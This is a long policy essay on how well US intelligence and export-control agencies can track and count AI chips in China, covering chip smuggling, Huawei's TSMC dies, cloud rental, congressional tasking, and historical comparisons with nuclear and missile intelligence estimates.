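In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought might end up in China. Reuters relied on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the server business. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reproduces the report. In 2024, one shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

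A tracker shows the government where a server went after its paperwork stopped being accurate, which sales records can't do. If the device keeps transmitting, it may lead to the building in China where somebody unpacked the server. The government could use this to find small data centres that look like ordinary buildings from above.

However, smugglers have learned about the trackers. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Supermicro servers. The repacking in the Supermicro scheme would have removed any tracker hidden in the original packaging, even if the smugglers didn't suspect one was there, and left only those inside the servers.

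Reuters couldn't find out how often authorities use trackers, but its sources said authorities put them only in selected shipments already under investigation. Trackers used this way are useful for building a case but much less useful for estimating how much is diverted in total. If the bureau tracked 200 random shipments to Southeast Asia and 10 turned up in China, it could estimate that about 5% of all such shipments were diverted, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 9%. If it instead tracked the 200 most suspicious shipments and 100 turned up in China, it would learn very little about the rest. Random tracking would be a cheap way to replace Epoch's guess about detection rates with a measurement, but the reporting gives no sign that anyone does it.

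### What an inspector can check

The bureau also does end-use checks, in which officers see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The Supermicro case shows how a front company can prepare for one. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of dummy servers (non-working copies) in a warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared some of the dummies again before the Commerce inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and Sun then lied to the Commerce officer.

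Prosecutors don't say whether the officer believed him. The deception would work only against an inspector who counted boxes and read labels. If half the servers were fake, an inspector who switched on five at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.5⁵), and if all were fake, the inspector would be certain to find one. Even that test would show only where the servers were on the day of the visit, and the owner could ship them to China the following week.

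The people who do visit may also be checking for something other than smuggling. One smuggler told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia staff. According to Epoch AI, which counts the order as smuggled, the staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

The bureau has few officers abroad, so it can check only a fraction of buyers. In China, it can't visit a company without the government's cooperation. An end-use check there could help confirm what a legal buyer did with its chips, but no owner of smuggled chips would volunteer for a visit. Washington therefore learns more from these checks about whether chips are missing from Malaysia than about how many have arrived in China.

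Chips could also report their own location. In the simplest version, a server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × 100 km per millisecond

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can be at most 200 km away, so it can't be in China, where the nearest data centres are well over 1,500 km from Singapore. An owner can delay the response to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without getting the chip's key. If a chip stopped responding, the bureau would at least have a reason to send someone to check.

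Members of Congress proposed requiring location checks in the Chip Security Act of 2025. Nvidia told Reuters that it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. Location checks would mainly help track chips sold after the checks are introduced, because owners of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China have no reason to install new software or connect their chips to an American server.

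### Huawei's chips from TSMC

The best evidence that the US government can't follow the chips well comes from the start of the supply chain. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which then notified the Commerce Department, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by The Japan Times (2024).

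Government officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that the breach involved more than 2 million dies, which TSMC had made for Huawei's 910B chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. The 910B has one, and the newer 910C has two. Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to place the orders, according to CSIS's paper *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

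SemiAnalysis puts the number of TSMC dies higher, at more than 2.9 million. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Making these chips would have taken about 2 million dies, not counting any that Huawei ruined in packaging. So TSMC's dies alone might have been enough for nearly every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in those two years. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, 2 million dies equal about 670,000 to 770,000 H100e, depending on which chip they go into. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggled compute, and outsiders usually count it as compute that China made itself.

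A lot depends on whether US officials or TSMC knew first. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024) notes that The Information had already reported a Commerce investigation into whether TSMC was making chips for Huawei. Officials may have had their own suspicions, but TSMC had notified the department a couple of weeks before the news broke, so its call may have prompted the investigation. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives another version, in which TSMC contacted the authorities after receiving a suspicious order for something that resembled the Huawei processor. In both versions, the publicly known tip came from a company.

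It seems unlikely that an intelligence agency knew about an operation of this size earlier and kept quiet to protect a source. Keeping Huawei from getting advanced chips was a central aim of US policy, and officials could have had TSMC stop the orders on some pretext without revealing how they knew. More plausibly, an agency had a piece of the information, such as a shell company's name, but didn't recognise what it meant.

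This failure happened because nobody had recognised that TSMC's customer was a front for Huawei. TSMC, one of the companies most willing to help Washington, already knew how many dies it had made and which customer had ordered them. Once it learned who the customer was, officials soon had a figure for the total. The two published counts still differ by 900,000 dies, or more than 300,000 H100e, so outsiders have only a wide range even though the breach is known and TSMC cooperated.

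Finding the problem didn't require secret collection either, since anyone with a 910B and the right laboratory could have opened the chip. TechInsights (2025) has since analysed the 910C as well and sold the results to its subscribers, who can include government agencies. A teardown identifies who made a chip and how, which agencies might otherwise spend years trying to steal, but it doesn't show how many more of the chips exist.

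The phone Huawei released in August 2023 is a weaker example. It contained an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many people who thought export controls had stopped China from making such chips. But the public's surprise doesn't show what intelligence agencies expected. A single phone also shows what a factory can make, but not how many AI chips it produces.

### Chips that never leave American ownership

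American companies still own the chips they rent out through the cloud, but the US government may not know how much of that compute goes to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e. Just 1% of that would be 160,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch's figure for the whole Supermicro scheme. The post's author isn't aware of any provider that tells the US government what percentage it rents to Chinese customers.

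Officials can investigate chip smuggling more easily than chip rental, in large part because of the law. Moving a restricted chip to China without a licence is a crime, so officials can investigate it, subpoena records and hide trackers. Renting the same chip to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia is generally legal, provided that the customer isn't on a sanctions list and doesn't use it for a prohibited purpose, so there is usually no crime to investigate. Prosecutors could get a rental contract as part of a smuggling case, but they have no grounds to ask for thousands of ordinary ones.

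A reporting rule would remove this obstacle, but the customer-identification rule proposed in January 2024 had not taken effect when ChinaTalk made its estimate in April 2026. ChinaTalk also suggests passing legislation such as the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips, and finding a way to make Nvidia tell the government who uses its chips at foreign-owned clouds in Southeast Asia.

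A reporting rule for American cloud providers would produce figures quickly, because they already bill their customers by the hour. The accuracy of those figures would depend on whether the rule also made providers identify each customer's ultimate owner, since Chinese labs can rent through intermediaries. The companies that hid Huawei's identity from TSMC when ordering millions of dies could presumably hide a customer's identity from a cloud provider too.

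Foreign and smaller operators would be harder to cover. ChinaTalk considers the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, the least understood part of the subject. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers who kept asking neoclouds for capacity, but couldn't find out how many neoclouds had agreed. Those based in the United States would have to obey a reporting rule. For those abroad, Washington could make reporting a condition of selling them more Nvidia chips. That would give it leverage over companies that want to grow, but much less over those that already have the chips they need.

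## Have US agencies been told to count Chinese compute, and can they analyse what they collect?

Producing an estimate takes more than access to the right records. Policymakers first have to ask for the information, which intelligence officers call tasking. Collectors then gather material, analysts who understand chips turn it into an estimate, and the estimate has to reach the officials who need it.

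If each of those four steps had an 80% chance of succeeding for a given fact, officials would learn it only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The steps aren't independent, since a subject the president cares about tends to get both good collectors and good analysts. Agencies also learn things nobody asked for. But a later step can fail after an earlier one succeeds, which is how the NSA could take more from Huawei than its analysts knew how to use.

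### What the public orders ask for

The president's priorities help determine a classified ranking of subjects and countries, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what the agencies collect. Outsiders can't see where Chinese compute ranks, so they have to look for hints in public directives and laws.

President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI made competitors' operations against the American AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority", according to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the memorandum also required the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, to review their priorities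 to better identify such threats. According to Lawfare, ODNI was also to look for weak points in the AI supply chain that foreigners might exploit.

All of this concerns foreign spying on American AI companies, not counting chips in China. The two tasks overlap a little, because an officer who tracks the theft of chip designs may also learn about China's chips. The memorandum also has a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI, which may contain further instructions.

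The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer, but its two relevant recommendations don't ask for a national total of Chinese compute. It recommended that the Commerce Department lead a new effort with intelligence officials to enforce chip export controls around the world, which would help agencies learn about smuggled chips. It also recommended that agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, which would help them learn what Chinese labs are running.

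Congress passes an intelligence authorisation act in most years, and these acts often order agencies to report on particular subjects. The one for fiscal year 2026 is part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It has separate sections on biotechnology and AI, and they are very different:

| | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate (the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement) of China's progress | Ordered | None listed |
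| Senior officials | One at each of six agencies, to coordinate work on the subject | Chief AI officers, for the agencies' own use of AI |
| Count of staff working on foreign threats | Ordered for every agency | None |
| Strategy for filling gaps in intelligence on China | Ordered, for Chinese investment in US biotechnology and acquisition of its intellectual property | None |

The act's AI sections cover protecting American AI from theft, using AI inside the agencies, and removing the DeepSeek app from their systems. Another section covers improving an existing requirement to monitor Iran's enrichment of uranium-235. So Congress is willing to publicly order estimates of foreign technology, including measurable quantities, but it didn't do so for Chinese compute in this act.

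Another, more relevant section of the act gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating intelligence on critical and emerging technologies, and for sharing that intelligence with departments including those that work on export controls. AI chips almost certainly count as such a technology. The strategy was due in mid-February 2026, and the director had another 30 days to send it to the committees. The act doesn't require the director to publish it. The act also doesn't specify which questions the agencies should answer, so a director could comply fully without anyone estimating China's compute.

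### The bills for 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee approved in May 2026, would go further. The director would have to give the president and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights. The assessment would have to cover any actual or suspected transfers of AI technology from the recipient country to China, and whether the agencies and American companies could detect leaks in near real time.

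That last item would be very useful to outsiders, because the bill calls for the assessments to be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. An assessment for Malaysia, for example, might show how much the agencies know about smuggling through the country. But the assessments wouldn't add up to China's total compute, because they would leave out Chinese-made chips and would cover smuggling only through countries that had applied for licences.

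The Senate Intelligence Committee says in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it is "unaware of any formal mechanism" for getting a full security assessment to the president and Congress before an important AI export. Committee members have access to far more information than the public does, so this is good evidence that nobody routinely produces such assessments. An agency could still keep an estimate of Chinese compute without using it in export decisions, so the committee's statement isn't evidence that no estimate exists.

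In the same report, the committee gave a serious order to improve knowledge of China's activities in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. It told the director to assess how well the agencies collect and analyse this information now, to plan for more staff and better collection, and to set out the cost for each of the next five years. The public report contains no similar order for compute.

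Such an order could be in the report's classified annex. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, and how the committee would divide it is almost entirely secret. The annex clearly covers more than budget figures, since Senators Wyden and Heinrich voted against the bill partly because of activities in the annex that they couldn't describe.

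The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said its bill had a strong focus on the global AI race. The committee's summary (2026) lists a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and much more money for using frontier AI models, but no estimate of China's chips. In both chambers, most of the public provisions on AI concern American AI and how the agencies use it.

### Reports that the public can read

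The Director of National Intelligence publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment, which summarises the agencies' views on dangers to the United States. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The edition didn't include an estimate of how many AI chips China has. The assessment covers the whole world in a few dozen pages and leaves out anything sensitive, so the omission doesn't show that the agencies lack one.

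The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military is a better comparison because it publishes quantities. Its 2024 edition estimated that China had more than 600 operational nuclear warheads, a figure readers can compare with earlier editions. A proposal listed in With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) would add to the report an assessment of China's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work people can). If Congress adopted the proposal, the Pentagon could meet the requirement by discussing models and research without counting chips.

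### Who would do the analysis?

In October 2021 the CIA created a China Mission Center and another centre that covers technology. Burns, then the CIA's director, wrote in 2024 that the share of the agency's budget devoted to China had more than doubled in two years. That money pays for work on many subjects, including Taiwan and Communist Party politics. Neither the budget nor the number of people who study AI chips is public.

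The team could be small. One ChinaTalk analyst made a usable estimate from public sources, and ten people with access to secret reports could probably do much better. But they would need an unusual mix of skills. Someone has to be able to read Chinese contracts, and someone has to know that a die isn't the same as a chip, or that a figure in petaflops means little without the numerical precision.

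This also makes it hard to know the effect of recent staff cuts. In 2025 the administration reportedly planned to cut about 1,200 CIA positions over several years, and the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would reduce ODNI's staff by more than 40%. Cuts of that size could leave a ten-person team intact or remove the only two people who understood the subject.

ODNI's budget also appears to be shrinking. Congress authorised $679 million for the director's management account in fiscal year 2026, and the Senate bill for 2027 would authorise $568 million, 16% less, although both allow additional classified amounts. The bill would also close a unit for innovation and a program to promote foreign languages that the agencies need. These cuts wouldn't necessarily reduce work on China. Senator Warner's office (2026) says the bill would provide more resources to recruit intelligence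 officers and to collect intelligence on adversaries.

The Senate bill would give ODNI more work, because its National Intelligence Council would write the export assessments. If Commerce granted 100 such licences a year and each assessment took two analysts two weeks, the work would occupy about eight people full time. Many of them could otherwise be estimating China's compute. They would learn a lot about diversion but have less time to study Huawei.

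AI could do some of the analysts' work. An analyst who reads 200 intercepted documents a day would need more than 200 years of work to read 10 million. A language model could translate them all and pick out the ones that mention chip orders, which is presumably one reason the House committee wants to pay for better models. Analysts would still have to check the important documents, since a model can misread a quantity or miss that two invoices describe the same shipment.

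### Getting the results to the people who need them

The Commerce Department isn't an intelligence agency, so its licensing officers can use an intelligence estimate only if another agency shares it with them. The 2026 law and the AI Action Plan both call for closer cooperation, which suggests that Congress and the White House weren't satisfied with the existing level.

One provision of the Senate bill could slow this down. Outside departments couldn't use intelligence data in agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, until the director had finished a review of access controls, which could take a year. Until then, Commerce staff could still read intelligence reports, but they couldn't, for instance, have an AI agent compare a year of intercepts with their licence records.

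The agencies also have to obtain the information. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants counterintelligence officials and the FBI to ask AI companies, including infrastructure providers, for information about foreigners who gain access to the companies' systems by fraud. That might expose a Chinese lab renting chips under a false name. But companies would not have to take part, and the request would not cover Chinese customers who rent chips openly and legally.

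### Buying the answer

Agencies can also buy research from private companies such as Strider, which sells intelligence drawn from open sources. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), which Strider produced with SCSP, a non-profit that works on technology competition, identifies 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, 106 operating and 101 announced. It records each one's address, capacity and main participants where possible. At least 88 of the 856 organisations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions.

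This is a good list of places for an agency to investigate, but it is much less useful as a count of compute. Strider mostly searched for sites that Chinese sources call intelligent computing or supercomputing centres, so it would tend to miss a private company's data hall that nobody had described that way. Its total of more than 750 exaflops covers 184 sites, including some not yet built. That total would be about 380,000 H100e if measured at 8-bit precision, or about 760,000 at 16-bit. Strider and SCSP conclude that China will exceed its official target of 105 exaflops for AI, but the government set its targets in 32-bit terms, so the two figures may be in different units.

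The public doesn't know how much the agencies rely on products like this for information on Chinese compute. Even Congress seems to lack a clear view of such purchases in general, because the House bill would require more detailed reporting on what the agencies spend on open-source and commercially available information. The Senate committee found that the NRO, which buys commercial satellite images, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which decides what images the government needs, were poorly aligned, and that this had contributed to shortfalls in basic imagery.

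The House bill might also widen the gap between what agencies and outsiders know. It would enforce restrictions on satellite companies with government contracts, to stop them from publishing sensitive images that could harm national security. The restrictions probably wouldn't cover images of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but that would depend on how officials defined "sensitive".

### Did DeepSeek surprise the government?

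An analyst could have seen from public sources that DeepSeek was close to the American labs before its R1 model surprised senior officials in January 2025. The company had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical paper.

The surprise therefore looks more like a failure to pay attention than a failure to collect information, but it is hard to say whose. The agencies may not have followed Chinese labs closely, their analysts may have read the papers and underestimated them, or senior officials may have missed a good warning. We can't tell which from public statements, and an official who should have noticed a development himself has some reason to say he was poorly warned.

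The episode is also very weak evidence about whether the agencies could count chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. That is about 0.1% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk later estimated were physically in China. An agency with an exact national total could have been just as surprised by R1 as everyone else, because predicting it would have required following DeepSeek's research.

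After the release, the argument turned to whether DeepSeek had many more chips than it had disclosed. An inventory from inside the company would have helped a great deal in answering that. The public doesn't know whether the US government had one in January 2025.

### Signs of a regular estimate

ChinaTalk's Zakaria hoped that the government secretly kept a credible estimate, and offered his own in case it didn't. He follows the subject closely, but his uncertainty is weak evidence either way, because anyone who had seen a classified estimate would have broken the law by telling him.

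Some public signs would be much stronger. Congress could order an annual estimate of Chinese compute, or a director could testify to a total, with a range and a confidence level, and update it the following year. The government could declassify the main judgements of a National Intelligence Estimate, or a senator could mention whether one exists. Senator Bennet did this on a different subject in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, where he complained that the government had no systematic intelligence assessment of settler violence in the West Bank.

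None of these signs appears for Chinese compute in the public provisions and reports described above. Suppose an outsider starts out 75% sure that some agency keeps a regular estimate. If one exists, she might have a 30% chance of finding a public order for it, since most tasking is secret. If none exists, the chance might still be 5%, because agencies sometimes fail to produce what Congress has ordered. Finding no order would then lower her confidence only to about 69%.

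Officials have occasionally given figures for parts of the subject, such as Huawei's chip production, so someone in government makes at least some estimates. The Commerce Department has reason to follow smuggling and Huawei's factories, the CIA to follow the leading labs, and the Pentagon to follow military computing. Each could do this well without anyone being responsible for combining the results, removing double-counted chips, and estimating what they all missed.

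## When secret and public estimates could later be checked, which was closer?

Outsiders can't check a classified estimate of Chinese compute, because they have neither the estimate nor the true figure. They sometimes have both for older subjects, because the United States has declassified or described many of its judgements about foreign weapons and technology, and inspectors, defectors or the countries themselves later revealed some of the facts.

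| Case | What people wanted to know | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow, Iran | Whether a secret plant existed | Agencies, by several years |
| Chinese missile silos, 2021 | Where they were | Agencies, probably by months |
| Iraq's calutrons, before 1991 | Whether they existed | Neither |
| Kangson, North Korea | What a building was for | Agencies, though they weren't certain |
| Al Kibar, Syria | What a building was for | Agencies, but late |
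| Soviet missiles, 1961 | How many | Agencies, once they had satellites |
| Soviet warheads and uranium | How many, how much | Probably neither |
| Iraq's weapons, 2002 | Whether it still had any | UN inspectors |
| Soviet computers | How good they were | Both about right |

### Large fixed sites

In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret plant inside a mountain near Qom, now known as Fordow. The plant was being built to enrich uranium, using fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. The public had not known about it. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that intelligence agencies had known about the site for several years and that it was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges.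 Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited a month later and found an unfinished plant with room for about that many.

After Iran's first secret enrichment plant, at Natanz, became public in 2002, the agencies suspected that Iran would build another and started searching. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* reports that spy satellites then showed digging at the mountain, and also mentions other sources of intelligence. Tunnel entrances don't reveal how many centrifuges will go inside, so the agencies probably got that number from documents, intercepted messages or people.

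It took the agencies much longer to be sure what the tunnels were for. The official at the briefing said they had information from the beginning that Iran intended a covert centrifuge plant. But according to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, they didn't obtain evidence that gave them high confidence until 2009. The government's talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, add that they still didn't know which type of centrifuge Iran would install.

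Inter Press Service was more sceptical. It pointed out that US agencies had judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iran probably hadn't restarted covert enrichment work by mid-2007, which implied that they had no evidence of a secret plant. US officials replied that the information about Fordow didn't contradict the estimate. Most likely the agencies found a suspicious tunnel early, had some reports about its purpose, and became confident only when the construction began to match those reports.

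They also chose not to tell anyone outside a small group of governments. The official said early disclosure would have been a terrible mistake, because a plant at that stage could have had multiple uses. The three governments went public only after Iran discovered that the plant was no longer secret. For several years, then, public ignorance of Fordow did not mean that the agencies were ignorant too.

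China's new missile silos are a less impressive case. In mid-2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite images to find about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in the Gansu desert. Weeks later the Federation of American Scientists found a second field of about 110 near Hami. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, responded on Twitter that the public was discovering the growing threat the command had been describing all along. It had warned about China's nuclear expansion in general terms but hadn't published the location of either field.

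The military plausibly already knew about the silos, since they were in open desert and Chinese missiles were among its most important targets. But its lead can't have been very long, because most of the construction was less than two years old. Finding a silo also doesn't show whether it contains a missile, just as finding a data hall doesn't show how many chips are inside.

Western intelligence agencies and the IAEA both missed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme. In the 1980s Iraq built calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned them as inefficient. Western agencies were looking for more modern methods, and Iraq could make much of the equipment itself, so its purchases attracted less attention. The IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared and found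 nothing wrong there.

The programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a defector described it and, in June, inspectors filmed trucks carrying calutrons out of a military base. The coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the air campaign began, and inspectors later found more than 20. The agencies had pictures of some of the buildings but had not recognised their purpose, much as officials later failed to recognise that Huawei was behind TSMC's customer.

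### What a building was for

North Korea built a large hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, between 2001 and 2003. US agencies had watched it for more than a decade before the public heard of it, according to 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, revealed the site in May 2018 after hearing about it from government sources.

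A team at the Middlebury Institute began its own search after The Washington Post reported on the site, and soon found the building. The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) published the location in July, after US intelligence sources had confirmed it. The hall had been visible in commercial images for 15 years, but outsiders had no reason to look at that building until the leak.

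The agencies weren't certain what Kangson was for either. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) complained that a later press report had left out all of the uncertainties that intelligence agencies held. In 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, went further and argued that it wasn't an enrichment plant at all. He set out his reasons in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020):

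- Enrichment plants need air conditioning to protect the centrifuges, but no units were visible.
- The building seemed to have a heavy upper floor, which would be dangerous above centrifuges in an earthquake.
- The hall looked taller than centrifuges require, and more like a machine shop.
- Governments that monitored the site hadn't seen anyone moving cylinders of uranium gas, although a plant of that size would need 40 to 60 such transfers a year.

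Heinonen concluded that the site probably made centrifuge parts, but he was very likely wrong. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges, and NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) matched them to Kangson. *North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, which first revealed the site, reaches the same conclusion. CSIS reports that the head of the IAEA now publicly calls it an enrichment plant. No inspector has been inside, so some doubt remains.

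The missing cylinders were weaker evidence than they seemed. If there were 50 transfers a year and each took an hour in the open, a satellite that photographed the site once a week at a random time would catch one about every three years. With a picture every day it would catch about two a year, and an analyst would still have to notice them. Heinonen assumed that governments watched the site continuously, which satellites in 2020 probably couldn't do.

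He estimated the plant's size much more accurately than he judged its purpose. From the floor space, he calculated that the hall could hold 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges. After North Korea released the photographs of the interior, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* estimated 3,936, enough to make about 70 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. The public estimate made from above was within about 50% of the one made from the photographs.

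The dispute is now about a newer extension of the building. In Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site*, one analyst says the extension holds equipment to run the centrifuges, while Heinonen thinks its partitions are better suited to offices and storage. Identifying the main hall has also helped in assessing other sites. According to BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026), the IAEA is monitoring a new building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, partly because it resembles Kangson.

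Syria's reactor at Al Kibar was even harder to identify from above. American analysts had noticed a large building near the Euphrates but couldn't explain it. Syria had hidden the reactor's shape with extra walls and a roof, and had avoided the air defences and heavy guard that might have given it away. In spring 2007 US officials received photographs, reportedly from Israel, taken on the ground and inside the building. The photographs showed a reactor under construction that looked like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

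Israel bombed the site that September. Public researchers hadn't known about it, and used news of the attack to find it in commercial images the next month. US officials said in 2008 that they had high confidence that the building had been a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. A few photographs from inside the building had settled that it was a reactor, which years of overhead images couldn't do, but they didn't show what Syria planned to do with it.

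### How many missiles, warheads and tonnes of uranium

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that the Soviets would have 1,000 by 1961. A National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 a new estimate cut the number to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the true number of operational launchers at about four.

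The first estimate was therefore too high by a factor of 35 to 50, and the second by a factor of about 2.5 to 6. Much of the improvement came from Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, which returned its first film in August 1960. Early Soviet missiles were enormous and needed large launch sites close to a railway. Once analysts had pictures of most of the rail network, they could treat stretches without launch sites as evidence that no missiles were there.

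The public estimates weren't independent of the secret ones, because Alsop and several senators drew on leaks, often from Air Force officers whose figures were higher than the CIA's. So when outsiders and insiders agree, it may be because they have been talking to each other.

Warheads are small enough to fit in a bunker, so satellites can't count them. In 1992 a CIA official told Congress that the former Soviet states had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, give or take 5,000. The following year Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, said the Soviet stockpile had peaked at 45,000 in 1986, roughly 12,000 more than Western experts had generally believed. He also said the country had made more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, over twice the common Western estimate.

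Mikhailov had some reason to present the stockpile as large, because Russia had just agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of this uranium, and no outsider has inspected all of it. Later independent estimates support a uranium total of about that size but put the peak number of warheads nearer 40,000. The CIA's range for 1992 may also have been right, because the Soviet Union had been retiring warheads since 1986. But that range was still 10,000 warheads wide after the agency had made this one of its highest priorities for four decades.

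The uranium estimate is the closest of these cases to counting chips. Analysts often had to start by estimating the electricity supply. In 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid, which helped the CIA work out how much power reached the region's nuclear plants. To estimate uranium output from that power, analysts had to assume how efficient the machines were.

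From the 1960s the Soviet Union replaced its old enrichment machines with centrifuges, which need only a small fraction of the electricity for the same output. It kept the change secret from the public until the late 1980s. An analyst who estimated production from electricity use and assumed the old machines were still running would have got a figure much too low, just as someone who assumes Huawei hardware will underestimate the computing power of a building full of Nvidia's newest chips. It isn't clear how much of the Western underestimate this explains.

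### Weapons that weren't there

The agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, they judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them believed that it had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country with access to its documents, sites and scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission later called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgements about these weapons.

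UN inspectors, whose findings were public, were closer than the CIA on Iraq's nuclear programme. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no evidence that the programme had been revived. Unlike the CIA, they could enter suspected buildings. Most Americans relied on what the government told them.

The agencies had very little fresh information because the previous inspectors had left in 1998. They gave too much weight to an Iraqi defector in Germany who invented stories about mobile biological laboratories. Most agencies also thought that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, although Energy Department experts correctly thought they were for rockets. Analysts had missed the calutrons before 1991, so they were quick to interpret missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

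An estimate of smuggled chips could go wrong in the same way. If an agency is convinced that smuggling is widespread, it may assume that every server missing from a warehouse in Malaysia has reached China. Secret reports would correct that assumption only if some of them could show that a server had gone elsewhere.

### Soviet computers and stolen technology

The CIA also studied Soviet computing for decades, and many of its reports are now public. Its analysts followed new models, production problems and the large Ryad series, which copied IBM's System/360. They generally judged that the Soviet Union was years behind the United States. Academics such as Seymour Goodman reached similar conclusions from trade literature, technical papers and visits. The collapse of the Soviet computer industry in the 1990s gave little reason to doubt these conclusions.

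This was a limited success for secret collection, because outsiders could also see how well the machines worked when the Soviet Union exhibited them and sold them across Eastern Europe. It was harder to know how many computers the country had and which ones the military used, which are the questions most like today's about China. There seems to be no well-known study that checks the CIA's figures for these against Soviet records.

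More is public about how the CIA learned the scale of Soviet technology theft. In 1981 France told the United States about Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents. The documents listed the Western technology, including computers and semiconductors, that Soviet organisations had requested and what the KGB had obtained for them. American officials learned more from this one well-placed source than from years of following individual cases. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case, later wrote that the scale of the theft was far greater than they had realised.

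Vetrov could do this because the theft was centrally organised. Soviet ministries sent in requests, and one system tracked them. Chip smuggling has no central register, so the closest equivalent a spy could copy today might be Chinese customs declarations.

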